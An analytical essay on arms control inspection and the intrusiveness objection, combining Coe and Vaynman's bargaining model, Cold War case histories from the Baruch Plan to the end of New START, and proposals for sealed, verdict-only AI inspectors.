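# AI inspectors for arms control and the objection that inspection is espionage

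## Why inspection exposes secrets, and what an AI inspector would change

Arms control verification is how the parties to an agreement establish whether the others are keeping it. The inspecting state wants assurance about the host state's weapons, factories or bases. It can get some of that assurance from a distance, through its own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. The rest requires somebody to go inside, which governments have often resisted. Their complaint, the intrusiveness objection, is that an inspector who has come to count missiles also sees things unrelated to the count. The Soviet Union raised this objection for decades. In early 1963, as Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026), Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven.

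Some recent proposals would replace human inspectors with an AI inspector, an AI system that examines the secret material and issues the verdict. The aim is verdict-only inspection, which is designed to reveal only whether the host state complies. The idea's value depends on whether such an inspector can work and whether a rival would accept one built by the leading power.

### One visit, two kinds of information

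When an inspector visits a naval base to check a battleship limited by treaty, the host has to worry about everything else the inspector sees or picks up on the way in and out, even the dust on their shoes, as Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. The worry is reasonable, because American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly tolerated. Sometimes the treaty information is itself dangerous, since an adversary can use a list of bases where a weapon may not be kept as a list of targets.

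The starkest case in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors had to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the 2003 war followed.

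A host may also have weakness to hide. In 1932 Britain was not cheating on any agreement, but the Admiralty opposed inspection because stocks of some war materials were dangerously low, and were adequate only as long as nobody abroad knew. If France found out, it would doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Large warships were harder to hide. They took years to build, mostly in the open, so ordinary espionage could count them. The great powers limited warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces.

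### Coe and Vaynman's condition

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating, the usual explanation, cannot fully explain why arms control is rare. World military spending came to about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and rivals who could hold the same balance of power at a lower level of arms would both save money. If cheating is the worry, the host can allow enough inspection to make cheating impossible to hide. Hosts must therefore have some other reason to limit inspection, and Coe and Vaynman's answer is that inspection can itself shift the balance of power.

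In the model, two states divide something worth 1 unit in each period. They discount future periods by a factor δ, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1−δ). In any period the host can try to arm, at a cost k, and succeeds with probability λ. The inspecting state sees a success at once and detects a failed attempt with probability τ. It can respond with war, limited strikes or an arms race of its own, all of which are modeled as one costly conflict. Opening up to inspection raises τ. It may also raise I(τ), the inspecting state's expected return from a conflict, and lower H(τ), the host's return, because the inspecting state knows where to aim.

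A deal then has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement deters the host from cheating. Where the inspecting state would answer detected cheating with conflict, it reads:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)] · S ≥ δλ[H_new − H(τ)] − k

The left side is the probability that an attempt is discovered, multiplied by S, the value that conflict would destroy and the deal preserves. The right side is the host's expected gain from arming, minus the cost, where H_new is the host's return from conflict once it has the new weapons. τ_min is the lowest τ that meets this requirement.

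The security requirement deters the inspecting state from exploiting what it has learned. With some rearrangement of the published formula, it reads:

I(τ) + H_exit ≤ 1/(1−δ)

H_exit is what the host could expect if it expelled the inspectors and armed openly. It equals λH_new + (1−λ)H_0 − k/δ, where H_0 is the host's prospect without a deal. The deal must give each side at least what it could get by leaving, and the two shares cannot add up to more than there is to divide. τ_max is the highest τ that meets both conditions. When national technical means are not enough on their own, a deal exists if and only if τ_min ≤ τ_max.

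Here is an invented example in which the condition fails. Let δ be 0.9, so that there are 10 units to divide, and let λ be 0.1 and k be 0.18. If conflict came today, the inspecting state could expect 6.2 units and the host 3, with 0.8 destroyed. A newly armed host could expect 8. The inspecting state can detect nothing from outside. Full openness (τ = 1) would reveal secrets that shift 2 expected units from the host to the inspecting state, and partial openness would shift a proportional share. So the inspecting state could expect I(τ) = 6.2 + 2τ and the host H(τ) = 3 − 2τ.

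The transparency requirement becomes 0.072 + 0.648τ ≥ 0.27 + 0.18τ, which holds only if τ is at least 0.42. H_exit is 0.8 + 2.7 − 0.2 = 3.3 units, so the security requirement becomes 6.2 + 2τ + 3.3 ≤ 10, which holds only if τ is at most 0.25. No level of monitoring meets both requirements. At τ = 0.2 the host is safe but would cheat, while at τ = 0.5 it would not cheat, but the inspecting state would do better to attack using what it had learned. Between 0.25 and 0.42, both requirements fail.

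In the model, if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible because both sides would save the cost of arming. This would hold however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side responded. The result is the best theoretical argument for verdict-only inspection, but it depends heavily on the assumption that rivals want the savings.

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025), however, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to keep, and that these opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. Coe and Vaynman would reply that a state's aims don't matter if monitoring is good enough, since it cannot cheat unseen. But their own naval case gives Trachtenberg some support, because Germany and Japan abandoned the naval treaties after their politics changed, even though monitoring was easy.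 Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more modestly that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before enforcement matters, and finds little sign of that today.

The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for about 40% of world military spending over two centuries. They found the trade-off at work in those settings, but it did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Historians can also only infer I(τ) from what officials wrote and said. Still, the Iraqi and British records show governments refusing inspection for the reason the theory predicts, at times when they had no violation to hide.

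### What a verdict-only inspector changes

Coe and Vaynman mention one solution, a third party that gets full access and reveals only whether the host is complying. This removes the trade-off in principle, but both sides may distrust the third party. The host may suspect that its enemy has spies inside it, as the United States reportedly had inside the UN commission in Iraq, and the inspecting state may suspect that it would withhold evidence of cheating. An AI inspector is a new candidate for the third-party role.

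With ordinary inspection, every extra door opened raises both τ and I(τ). A verdict-only AI inspector would weaken this link. It could look at everything, which raises τ, while the inspecting state received only a yes or no, which keeps I(τ) close to its earlier level. Anything the inspecting state learns beyond the agreed verdict is leakage, which engineers can measure in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

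Here is the same example with the secrets lost at full openness cut from 2 units to nothing:

| Value of secrets lost at full openness | Lowest τ that deters the host from cheating | Highest τ that is safe for the host | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.42 | 0.25 | No |
| 1.33 units | 0.375 | 0.375 | Only just |
| 0.5 units | 0.33 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 units | 0.31 | 1 | Yes |

A deal becomes possible once the loss falls by a third. The exact fraction depends on the numbers used, but in general an AI inspector can leak some information and still make a deal possible. Unfortunately, nobody knows how to convert bits of leaked information into military value. A million bits about a factory canteen may be worth nothing, while a few dozen could give the position of a command bunker.

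A verdict cannot protect every secret. A verdict that British stocks lay below some treaty ceiling would have concealed how far below. But if the treaty bans missiles from a particular base, a clean verdict necessarily reveals that the base has none, however the inspector is engineered. A verdict of "violation" is harder to handle, because the inspecting state will want to see proof before it does anything drastic, and the proof is likely to contain the secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect their results to hold at a modest rate of false alarms, but the higher the rate, the less a host gains by complying.

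### An inspector that cannot remember

The host needs what Vaynman calls "demonstrable control," which means limits on what an inspection collects and a way to show that the limits held. The host has little such control over a human inspector. It can choose the route and the length of the visit, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking around. Even if it confiscates his notes afterwards, it cannot establish what he remembers. A fixed camera gives the host more control because the two sides can agree on its resolution and line of sight.

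An AI inspector could in theory combine a human inspector's judgement with the limits of a camera. Engineers can seal the computer that runs it, restrict its output to one agreed answer and erase its memory before anything leaves the site. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches*, a set of proposals from the research group Forethought, outlines a version for any two organisations. They jointly contract an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor goes through all of one side's data, asks for anything important that seems to be missing, and reports to both, after which the data is deleted from its servers. In this simple version, the inspected side must still trust whoever runs the servers and has little way to check that the data was deleted. A more ambitious version would give both sides grounds to trust the hardware itself. Forethought rates the idea as technically difficult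 because the really useful versions may need very high reliability. *Auditor in a box*, a small working prototype, runs an openly available language model inside protected hardware, where it executes only commands that both parties have agreed on.

Vaynman herself expected AI to make agreements *less* likely. She reasoned that states keep their algorithms secret, so a host could not find out what a rival's system could extract from the data, and that neural networks are opaque even to their owners. She also worried that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier report something absurd, and that the host often supplies the baseline data the system would learn from. In the model's terms, the secrecy makes the host fear a high I(τ), and the trickery lowers τ.

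The strongest case for a sealed inspector concerns I(τ). Vaynman mostly had in mind AI that belongs to the inspecting state and works on data that state can keep. If both sides can examine the model beforehand, and the host controls every wire that leaves the box, the host can limit what comes out without understanding the network. This does not help with τ. A host that knows the model thoroughly can also practise fooling it, so letting both sides examine it may reassure the host but worry the inspecting state.

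An AI inspector can work if it catches enough cheating and leaks little enough. Whether a rival would trust it depends on what each side believes about how much it catches and leaks. If the host believes the device leaks, the effect on a treaty is the same as if it did, even if it leaks nothing. Coe and Vaynman's theory helps less with this question of trust, because it assumes that both states already know every parameter of the game.

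### AI as the inspector and AI as the thing inspected

AI can also be the thing inspected. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes about tools for checking whether states and firms follow rules about AI, without making them expose their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the challenges of such verification. This kind of verification doesn't require an AI inspector, and an AI inspector can examine a warhead that contains no software.

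AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents, possibly the company's own, to search a company's data for violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a classifier that screens the inputs and outputs of AI models for uses that a treaty forbids, and puts it one to two years away. Such a classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because serious cheating would probably take many queries and one confirmed hit would be enough. If it caught only 1% of forbidden queries, independently of one another, a programme of 500 queries would still have a 99% chance of being flagged at least once. The hard part is confirming that a flagged query was a violation, and according to the report, there is probably no easy way to do that without leaking sensitive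 information.

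## Soviet refusals of inspection, 1946 to 1963, and their end in 1987

Between 1946 and 1963 the Soviet Union rejected three large inspection schemes. Some American officials thought Moscow feared that inspectors would spy and pick out targets, others that it was hiding how weak it was, and others that it wanted a pretext to avoid limits on its weapons. The reason matters for AI inspectors, because a device that keeps secrets can ease a fear of spying but won't win over a government that is using that fear as a pretext.

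### The Baruch Plan, 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American presidential adviser, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would have controlled all nuclear production, research and technical information, with international inspections and continuous monitoring (Nuremberg Media, *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations*, 2021). The authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the control of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had the only atomic bombs and could count on most of the votes.

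Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed his own treaty. Governments would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. In practice, the United States would have given up its bombs and relied on Soviet courts to punish Soviet bomb-makers. On 24 July Gromyko rejected Baruch's plan outright.

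The American ambassador in Moscow thought the Soviet counter-proposal was a manoeuvre. Smith (1946), in the telegram *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called it "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection. He suggested that Washington test Moscow by offering to discuss limits on all weapons, not just atomic ones, if inspectors could move freely through military sites and factories. A refusal would show everyone what Moscow's proposals were worth. But Smith added that Washington should make the offer only if it was sincere, and that he could not judge how the American public would react.

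Gromyko himself complained about monopoly and timing. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947), he argued that the plan would secure one country's monopoly of atomic energy, and that Washington would not ban the bomb until a complete control system existed. He said that work on inspection could continue after a ban, and that the dispute had already wasted eight months. A December 1946 text published by the Wilson Center contains the counter-argument that a ban alone could not protect countries that obeyed the ban from those that evaded it.

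The Soviet Union did not test an atomic bomb until 1949, so inspectors in 1946 would have seen how far behind it was and where it was doing the work. In a 1951 paper that Coe and Vaynman quote, the CIA estimated what each side would learn from a mutual inspection of armed forces. It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" on atomic research, where its intelligence was poor. But inspectors would also pick up "collateral" information about the economy, weapon quality, troop training and equipment upkeep, and the CIA expected the United States to gain more of this because Soviet society was so closed.

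It's hard to tell a pretext from ordinary bargaining in this episode, because each plan required the other side to go first. Gromyko wanted the Americans to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, and Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open up to inspection while the Americans still had their bombs.

### Open Skies, 1955

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. Earlier American plans had used aerial photography to check promised weapons cuts, but Eisenhower wanted it as a guard against surprise attack, even before anyone had agreed to cuts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), the photographs would have been used to look for new airfields, missile-launching platforms, secret atomic factories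 and troop movements.

The Soviet premier, Marshal Bulganin, replied on 4 August that either country was large enough to hide anything, and that the plan left out forces stationed abroad. The Americans then added both sides' overseas bases. By the winter Soviet officials had a stronger objection, that the photographs would give the US Air Force its targets. They also accused Washington of wanting "control without disarmament." In November the foreign minister, Molotov, said he would consider aerial photography in the final stage of disarmament, when the powers would abolish atomic weapons. In the magazine's view, neither side had any intention of reaching that stage. By the next summer Gromyko said the flights had nothing to do with disarmament, although a Soviet plan in March had listed them as a possible method of control.

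The exchange would have been very unequal. As the magazine conceded, anyone who hired a private plane could already photograph 99% of the United States. American aerial photography of the Soviet Union was patchy, because planes that flew far past the border risked being shot down. The flights would also have photographed the Soviet forced-labour camps. A photograph detailed enough to reveal a new airfield can also help somebody bomb it, so the complaint about targets was reasonable, even if Moscow also found it convenient.

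The United States, too, made offers that it thought the Communists would never accept. In 1952 it proposed a ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for itself, the Soviet Union and China. When Moscow accepted 1.5 million in May 1955, the United States shelved the offer because it would have meant stripping its overseas bases of troops. Coe and Vaynman also find that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have thought unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and give it the moral advantage.

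The complaint about the order of events pointed to a real contradiction, which the Soviet government described in a 1959 proposal to the United Nations. Disarmament required foreign inspectors inside military sites, but until disarmament was complete, a rival could use what the inspectors learned against the host. The Soviet government proposed increasing inspection in stages, in step with the arms cuts.

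### The test ban and the annual quota, 1958 to 1963

The talks on banning nuclear tests got further. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect a secret explosion. They recommended 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships, which would record sound waves, earth tremors and radio signals and collect radioactive debris. Between 15 and 20 of the stations would have been on Soviet soil, each with a staff of 30 or more, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account written for the CIA.

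The instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Scoville expected the network to leave unexplained 20 to 100 tremors a year that were at least as strong as a five-kiloton bomb, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. Since the stations could place a tremor only to within about five miles, a team might have had to search nearly 80 square miles, and it would very likely have seen any missile base there. The team would have looked for recently used mine shafts and tunnels, excavations, supplies and instruments. If suspicion was very high, it might have drilled hundreds of feet down for a radioactive sample.

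Moscow at first wanted a veto over each visit. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed number of visits a year instead, which would make it unnecessary to vote on each one. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the bargaining over that number through declassified American documents:

| Date | Soviet position on visits per year | American and British position |
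|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| Spring 1961 | No constructive reply, in Washington's view | As few as 12 |
| November 1961 | None | Inspection still necessary |
| January 1963 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| July 1963 | None | Agreed to a treaty that needed no visits |

Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five inspections. Daley recalls Washington's figure as seven, which lies between five and its formal position. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection, and that Western scientists who called for inspections were helping to bring spies into the Soviet Union.

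The number of inspections the United States asked for rested partly on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that small earthquakes were much more common in the Soviet Union than the Geneva experts had thought. More earthquakes would mean more unexplained tremors for inspectors to investigate. Soviet negotiators rightly disputed the estimate, but the analysis was so highly classified that nobody found the error for years.

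Both governments also considered replacing some of the people with machines. In November 1962 the Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors ("black boxes") in place of manned stations, which the Soviets assumed would house spies. Khrushchev later accepted that foreigners could help to manage the boxes. The boxes might have satisfied the Soviets, but Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, would not rely on them much because he did not believe they could tell a test from an earthquake by themselves.

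In July 1963 the American and British envoys offered Khrushchev safeguards against espionage. He compared the offer to a cat's promise not to touch the bacon, and withdrew all his earlier concessions on inspection. The three governments then quickly agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This ban required no on-site inspections. Underground testing stayed legal and became routine.

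### Fear, weakness or pretext?

American records show that the Soviets had good reason to fear spying. At a White House meeting in January 1959, Eisenhower and his advisers discussed the value of having "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford find that officials saw inspection as a way to open up Soviet society, and judge that Khrushchev's suspicions were "not completely off the mark." A few months before Khrushchev's outburst to the British ambassador, the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed important military secrets to the West. A top-secret 1963 paper for the American arms control agency, cited by Coe and Vaynman, concluded that Moscow's main worry was that inspectors might find information useful for a strike on Soviet forces. A lesser worry was that an outside authority would operate on Soviet soil beyond the leadership's control.

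The best evidence that the Soviet Union refused inspection to conceal weakness comes from Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, who spent five hours with Khrushchev on 25 July 1962. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reprints his reports. Thompson defended an American plan that divided each country into zones and tied inspection to disarmament, so that if the first stage cut weapons by 30%, inspectors could visit only 30% of the zones. Khrushchev answered that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans knew where they were, so they could easily arrange to inspect every base. He also said that nobody could know what a 30% cut was without knowing the total. Three days later Thompson wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that Washington wanted to locate his missiles, "but probably more important he wants to conceal his relative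 weakness."

This was one diplomat's inference, and the same telegram underestimated how many test-ban inspections Khrushchev would accept. Thompson thought he would agree to one or two a year at most, and probably none. Within about five months Khrushchev was offering two or three. But Khrushchev later agreed with Thompson about Soviet weakness, writing in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

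It is hard to separate the Soviet fear of inspection from Soviet weakness. A state with thousands of well-scattered missiles can tolerate an enemy finding a few of them, but a state with only a handful cannot. The zonal plan would have revealed the locations of some Soviet bases and the approximate total. If inspectors found six bases in a random 30% of the country, they would know where those six were and could estimate that there were about twenty altogether.

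The evidence fits the pretext theory less well, at least for the test ban. According to Scoville, many American delegates went to Geneva in 1958 suspecting that Moscow hoped to test in secret while the West refrained from testing, but all the Western delegates he discussed it with had changed their minds. The Soviet team pressed for a network that could detect explosions of one kiloton, although a country planning to cheat would have preferred a less sensitive one. They fought hardest over foreign observers, overflights and access to Soviet territory, then conceded on all three. The experts' report did not commit any government to a treaty, so Moscow risked little by making these concessions. But Scoville predicted that Moscow would openly break a moratorium before it risked being caught cheating, and in September 1961 it resumed testing after announcing that it would.

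Moscow also accepted on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where inspectors threatened no Soviet military secrets, and it accepted a real limit on testing in 1963 once inspection was no longer required. A government that objected to every limit would have refused both. Molotov's offer to allow photography in a final stage that would never come fits the pretext theory much better.

Fear of spying does not fully explain the dispute over the quota, however. If Khrushchev could tolerate three visits, two more would have exposed little extra, especially with agreed rules on where inspectors could go. The dispute came partly from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev claimed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four visits would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. Khrushchev may have felt that he had already agreed to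 what the Americans wanted, and that they had then asked for more.

### Why Moscow said yes in 1987

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could count fixed silos, but these missiles travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night. The treaty therefore let inspectors check the declared stocks, watch missiles being destroyed, confirm that sites had closed, make visits at short notice and keep a permanent watch at the gate of one factory in each country.

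The Soviet refusals ended in 1987 without a device that gave inspectors only a yes or no. The closest was an X-ray scanner at the gate of the Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. Their first stages were identical, so the scanner checked the dimensions of the second stage without anyone having to open the canister. It gave inspectors more than a yes or no, but much less than a full examination would have. Moscow later accused the Americans of collecting images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

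Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), explains agreements like this one by political volatility, meaning domestic changes that make a state's future policy harder to predict. In her account, a state that is sure its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. If a change in the rival's politics makes the state less sure, cooperation becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring to limit the damage from cheating. She calls this "risking." States that already expect each other to cooperate instead "hedge" against new doubts by turning an informal understanding into a formal agreement with light monitoring.

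Some invented numbers show how risking works. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without inspection but only 4 with it, because it finds out about the cheating in time. Inspection runs both ways, so the state also loses 2 by exposing its own secrets. If the state thinks its rival has a 10% chance of complying, the inspected deal is worth −4.6. At 50%, the inspected deal is worth 1, while a deal without inspection is worth −5. Inspection can therefore make a deal worthwhile even if the state thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply.

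Vaynman sees such doubts on both sides in 1987. On 10 September Reagan and his advisers met in a Miami hotel room to settle the remaining issues, especially verification. The advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. In Moscow, memos from late 1986 discussed Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the midterm elections. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether Washington was now serious about restraint, though she grants that precise accounts are scarce.

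American troubles may have encouraged Moscow later, but they cannot have caused the Politburo's vote on inspections in Europe, which took place in August 1986, before the scandal broke and before the midterms. Coe and Vaynman recount that Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganised and would "see all that shame," but the political members outvoted him. Gorbachev's rise is a more likely cause. It gave Washington reason to doubt its old view of the Soviet Union, and it put people in charge in Moscow who were less inclined to protect the army from embarrassment. Vaynman claims only that uncertainty makes agreements more likely, and volatility isn't sufficient by itself. Stalin's death in 1953 also unsettled Soviet politics, but Moscow refused Open Skies two years later.

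Coe and Vaynman argue that the refusals ended because both governments came to think inspection would do less harm. Soviet agencies reviewed the old fears and concluded they were exaggerated. Foreign minister Shevardnadze called the American demands "harmless enough," and later wrote that opposition to inspection had basically been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies." He meant failings that embarrassed officials, not ones an enemy could exploit in war. Inspections may even have helped Gorbachev, because they let him see what his own military industry was doing.

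Meanwhile, the Americans were asking for less. In the early 1980s they had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere." Critics nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. As agreement came closer, the Americans began to imagine Soviet inspectors near their own stealth aircraft and radar, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile factories, while Washington wanted inspectors only at the gates. Some of these offers were probably bluffs, but in the final weeks the Americans wanted to keep inspectors out of some of their own sites.

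These explanations largely fit together. In the invented example, an even chance of compliance makes a deal worthwhile when the harm from exposed secrets is 2, but not when it is 4. Political change could therefore produce a treaty only if inspection had become fairly harmless, or if the two sides had made it so. The INF Treaty also removed the old complaint about inspection before disarmament, because both sides were destroying an entire class of missiles while the inspectors were there. A missile's location mattered much less once it was about to be scrapped.

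### What an AI inspector could have met

An AI inspector would have been most useful for the test ban. Khrushchev feared what visitors would notice on the way to the site of a suspicious tremor. An AI system could have examined all the photographs and samples from those 80 square miles and reported only whether there had been a nuclear explosion, without mentioning the missile base. People would still have had to collect the samples and drill the holes, but the host state's own staff could have done that under the system's direction. Rusk's doubt about the black boxes would have remained, because a sealed AI inspector doesn't help the inspecting state if the evidence is too ambiguous for the AI to judge.

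A verdict-only inspector could also have answered one of Khrushchev's arguments to Thompson. He was right that a human inspector needs to know the total to confirm a 30% cut. A verdict-only inspector could count the missiles before and after, and report only whether the second number was no more than 70% of the first. If it revealed nothing else, the Americans would not have learned where the Soviet missiles were or how few there were before or after the cut. Khrushchev would also have had to believe that it revealed nothing else.

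A state would also need less confidence in its rival to take Vaynman's gamble. With the numbers above, it must believe that its rival is at least 43% likely to comply before it will accept an inspected deal. If inspection exposed no secrets, 29% would be enough.

A sealed device could not have settled the disputes over majority voting in the Baruch Plan, the American atomic monopoly or the overseas bases that Khrushchev wanted to include. It also could not have made the Americans disarm before inspections, or even during them. Open Skies did not limit any weapons, so the device would have had no compliance to report. The two sides could have used it to warn of a surprise attack instead, but Moscow would still have been accepting control without disarmament.

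The U.S. government might not have welcomed a sealed inspector either. Eisenhower's advisers valued inspection partly because it would put observers inside a closed country, and a machine that reported only violations would have given them no other information about that country.

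## Watching from outside with satellites and AI

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, fifteen years before a treaty let inspectors in. The limits covered only what each side could already count from space. Neither side had to admit inspectors, so the objection that inspection is intrusive did not arise, but anything satellites could not detect was left unlimited.

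### The 1972 agreements

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year agreement on the missiles themselves. A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* mentions intensive research into ways to check compliance without entering the other side's territory.

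Under Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) on missiles, each side checked the other with its own national technical means. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide things from them. But neither side had to change how it already built or overhauled weapons, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could go on doing so. This seems to have worried the Americans, who put on record how much Article V mattered to them where submarines were berthed or fitted out.

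The two governments agreed not to start building new fixed silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on 62. Neither side could enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15%. Silos and submarines were easy to count because they are big, few and slow to build.

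The agreement did not limit warheads, either on missiles or in storage. A silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or ten, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States was then fitting its missiles with several independently aimed warheads each. The agreement did not limit land-based mobile launchers either. The United States had wanted to ban them, but it withdrew the proposal to get the agreement signed and only declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

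National technical means also depended on secrecy. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, American verification worked partly because Moscow did not know when satellites were overhead or how much they could see. In 1979 Washington feared that the Soviets had obtained secret details about its satellites, and leaders in Congress questioned whether it could still verify the next agreement, SALT II. The same secrecy makes it hard to prove a violation to anyone else, and Vaynman says such accusations have a flavour of "just trust us." Publishing the evidence shows the other side what to hide next time.

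### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars, which detect incoming missiles, only on the edge of a country and facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors to warheads, and so become part of the nationwide defence that the treaty banned.

In July 1983 an American spy satellite found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, close to important missile bases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's archive, put it more than 450 miles from the nearest border and facing northeast. The border in that direction was almost 3,000 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The siting rule depended only on where the radar stood and which way it faced, and a satellite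 could measure both. But the Soviets had been working on the ten-storey building for several years before the Americans noticed it.

Moscow said the radar was for tracking spacecraft. The siting rule applied to early-warning radars, so the argument shifted from the radar's position to its purpose, which a photograph could not settle. By December 1986 at least one Soviet official had conceded in an internal note that the radar's orientation broke the treaty. Moscow also made countercharges. An internal Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, complained that the United States had put a large new radar into service in Greenland.

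For almost four years, the United States kept the best pictures secret. In April 1987, *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a satellite photograph from a Swedish company, Space Media Network. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the photograph appeared to confirm the American charge. Anyone could now check the radar's location without relying on the CIA, and Washington didn't have to reveal what its own satellites could do. A machine whose only output was "violation" would have given Washington much less to show its allies.

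The photograph did not produce an admission, however. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That autumn Moscow proposed turning the site into an international space research centre and transferred it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Washington insisted on demolition. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face," with the Americans determined to extract a confession that the Soviets were unwilling to give.

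In October 1989 the foreign minister, Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Asia Times attributes the admission to American pressure, because Washington had made progress in other arms talks depend on the radar. Shevardnadze presented it as part of a new policy of admitting mistakes, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported complaints at home, apparently from the military. Both explanations are plausible, and neither attributes much of the admission to the photographs. The photographs made the radar's location almost impossible to deny, but getting the violation acknowledged took more than six years from the first detection and a different Soviet leadership.

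### The end of New START

Later treaties used inspectors as well as satellites. The last of them, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. On ten of these, inspectors could go to an active base, choose a missile and count the bumps in a cover over its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. If the host said one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

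The pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Putin complained that the Americans want to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and yet "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities." Khrushchev had made a similar objection in the quarrel over the 1963 quota. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

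Nothing has replaced New START's inspections. In February, in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the United States and Russia had no arms control treaties, informal understandings or negotiations left, only a few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents and misreadings, which do not limit arsenals. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they announced no concrete agreement (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

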